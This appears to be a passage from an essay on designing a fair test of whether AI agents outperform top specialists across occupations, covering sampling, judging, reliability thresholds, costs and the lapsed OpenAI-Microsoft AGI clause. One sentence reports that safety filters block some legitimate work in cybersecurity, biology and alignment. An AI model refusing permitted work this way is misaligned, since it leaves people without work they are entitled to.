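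An agent can win most tasks overall and still be useless in an entire occupation. On GDPx, nearly every model scored zero on the finance and law tasks, whatever it scored elsewhere. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best overall, but GPT-6 Astra led in materials science and Gemini 4 Carbon led narrowly in software engineering. In late November GPT-6.2 Astra took first place overall, yet Kan and colleagues call it bad at software engineering. A fair report would therefore give both the overall share of tasks the agent wins and the number of occupations in which it wins most tasks.

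Because an agent's abilities are uneven, testers also can't skip fields and assume it does equally well there. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, Marcus recalls that IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and then failed as a tool for treating cancer. Current models are far more general than Watson, so success in one field is better evidence about others than it was then, but it still can't replace a test. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI". The label is a fair description of the model's uneven abilities, but it doesn't specify how much of the work the model still can't do well.

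### What a full test would need

A test of the strongest claim, that an agent is better than the best humans at tasks that don't require a body, would combine methods that already exist separately.

| Requirement | Closest existing examples |
|---|---|
| A published task list with fixed weights | O\*NET supplies a list; GDPval and *Agents' Last Exam* used US occupational data to choose fields |
| Random draws from the list | Rare; 17% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed drew at least some tasks at random |
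| Tasks the models have not seen | *TheoPhysEval* used unpublished problems; *Agents' Last Exam* keeps most of its tasks private |
| Top specialists with enough time and pay | Contests, in a few subjects; GDPval's professionals averaged 14 years' experience |
| Expert judges who don't know whose work they are judging | GDPval, imperfectly; METR's study with software maintainers |
| Repeated runs and a reliability threshold | τ-bench, METR and the Princeton group repeat runs but set no pass mark based on people |
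| A limit on cost | The Remote Labor Index capped spending on each project |
| A rule for failure, fixed in advance | Contests have one; GDPval and the Remote Labor Index report a rate without a pass mark |

Comparing an agent with the best humans can put the agent at an unfair disadvantage. If five specialists did each task and the agent had to beat the best of their five results, an agent exactly as good as each of them would win only one time in six, because the specialists would in effect get five attempts to the agent's one. A fairer method is to have the five do a qualifying task first, then have only the winner do the real one.

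The reliability threshold can change the verdict as much as the choice of humans to compare against. Suppose the agent does each task five times and wins a task only if judges prefer its work in at least four runs. An agent with an 80% chance of winning each run would win about 74% of the tasks. With a 60% chance, it would win only about 34%, even though judges would prefer its work in most runs. Five runs are also too few to detect rare disasters, so the rules should say that one dangerous error loses the task.

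Judges sometimes disagree about work of equal quality. Testers could measure this by including pairs in which specialists did both pieces. If judges' preferences in those pairs were close to random, a narrow win for the agent would be weak evidence that its work was better.

The rules also need to cover awkward cases, such as refusals, before anyone sees the results. Kan and colleagues say that safety filters lowered the overall scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, because the filters sometimes block work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. A company that decided afterwards whether to count refusals as losses would naturally choose the rule that helped it.

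Repeated testing can also produce a false verdict. Suppose an agent is better than people at exactly half the tasks and has a 2.5% chance of passing the test by luck. If a company tests 20 such versions on separate samples of tasks and announces any that pass, it has a 40% chance of announcing at least one false success. The company should have to register each test beforehand and publish the failures.

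Such a test would be expensive but affordable. With 200 tasks of ten hours each, and specialists and judges all paid $150 an hour, it would cost about $2.7 million, plus the cost of preparing the tasks and running the agent. Specialists would work 12,000 hours, making five qualifying attempts and one final attempt at each task. Judging would take another 6,000 hours, with three judges each spending an hour on every qualifying attempt and on each of the agent's five runs per task. Recruiting 1,000 leading specialists would probably be harder than paying them.

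Long projects would cost far more. Under the same design, adding twenty projects of three months, or about 500 hours, each would cost another $9 million for the specialists' time alone. Yet a test without long projects couldn't support a claim about all desk work, because some of the most valuable work takes months. Testers might have to use existing human work as the baseline for these projects, as the Remote Labor Index does, and accept a weaker comparison.

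### Who gets to decide

For several years, whether AI had reached this level was also a legal question, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on AGI not having arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from 2019 onwards. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague for a contract. According to documents that the news site The Information described in December 2024, a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

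A profit test is much easier to apply than a test of performance on most tasks, but it doesn't measure how capable a system is. A company could earn $100 billion from a popular assistant that is worse than professionals at nearly everything. It could also build a system that outperforms everyone and earn little from it because competitors offer the same thing cheaply.

In October 2025 the two companies agreed instead that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's exclusive rights ran until AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods ran until the panel's verdict or through 2030, whichever came first. The panel would have had to judge a claim with very large sums at stake. In the statements Willison quotes, the companies don't specify who would sit on the panel or what evidence would be enough.

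The arrangement seems to have ended within seven months. In February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition and process were unchanged. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms under which its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor a panel. Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies, and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) read the new terms the same way. By the time Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September, such a statement had no consequence under the published terms.

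Other panels, such as the one behind the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone, have no legal power. The company Q16 planned to begin a quarterly assessment in October 2026, and its founder described the method in a comment on *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Panellists answer concrete questions about what changed in the past three months. Q16 then combines their answers into a number from 0 to 1 for how close they think AI is to a defined threshold, and publishes their disagreements.

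A panel can weigh evidence that doesn't fit on one scale, such as a brilliant proof and a botched spreadsheet. But its verdict can't be better than its members' evidence, and none of them currently has results from a random sample of tasks. Experts would probably be more useful earlier, in choosing the list of tasks, approving the rules and checking that the testers followed them. Q16's founder admits that the company hasn't worked out how to define the threshold.
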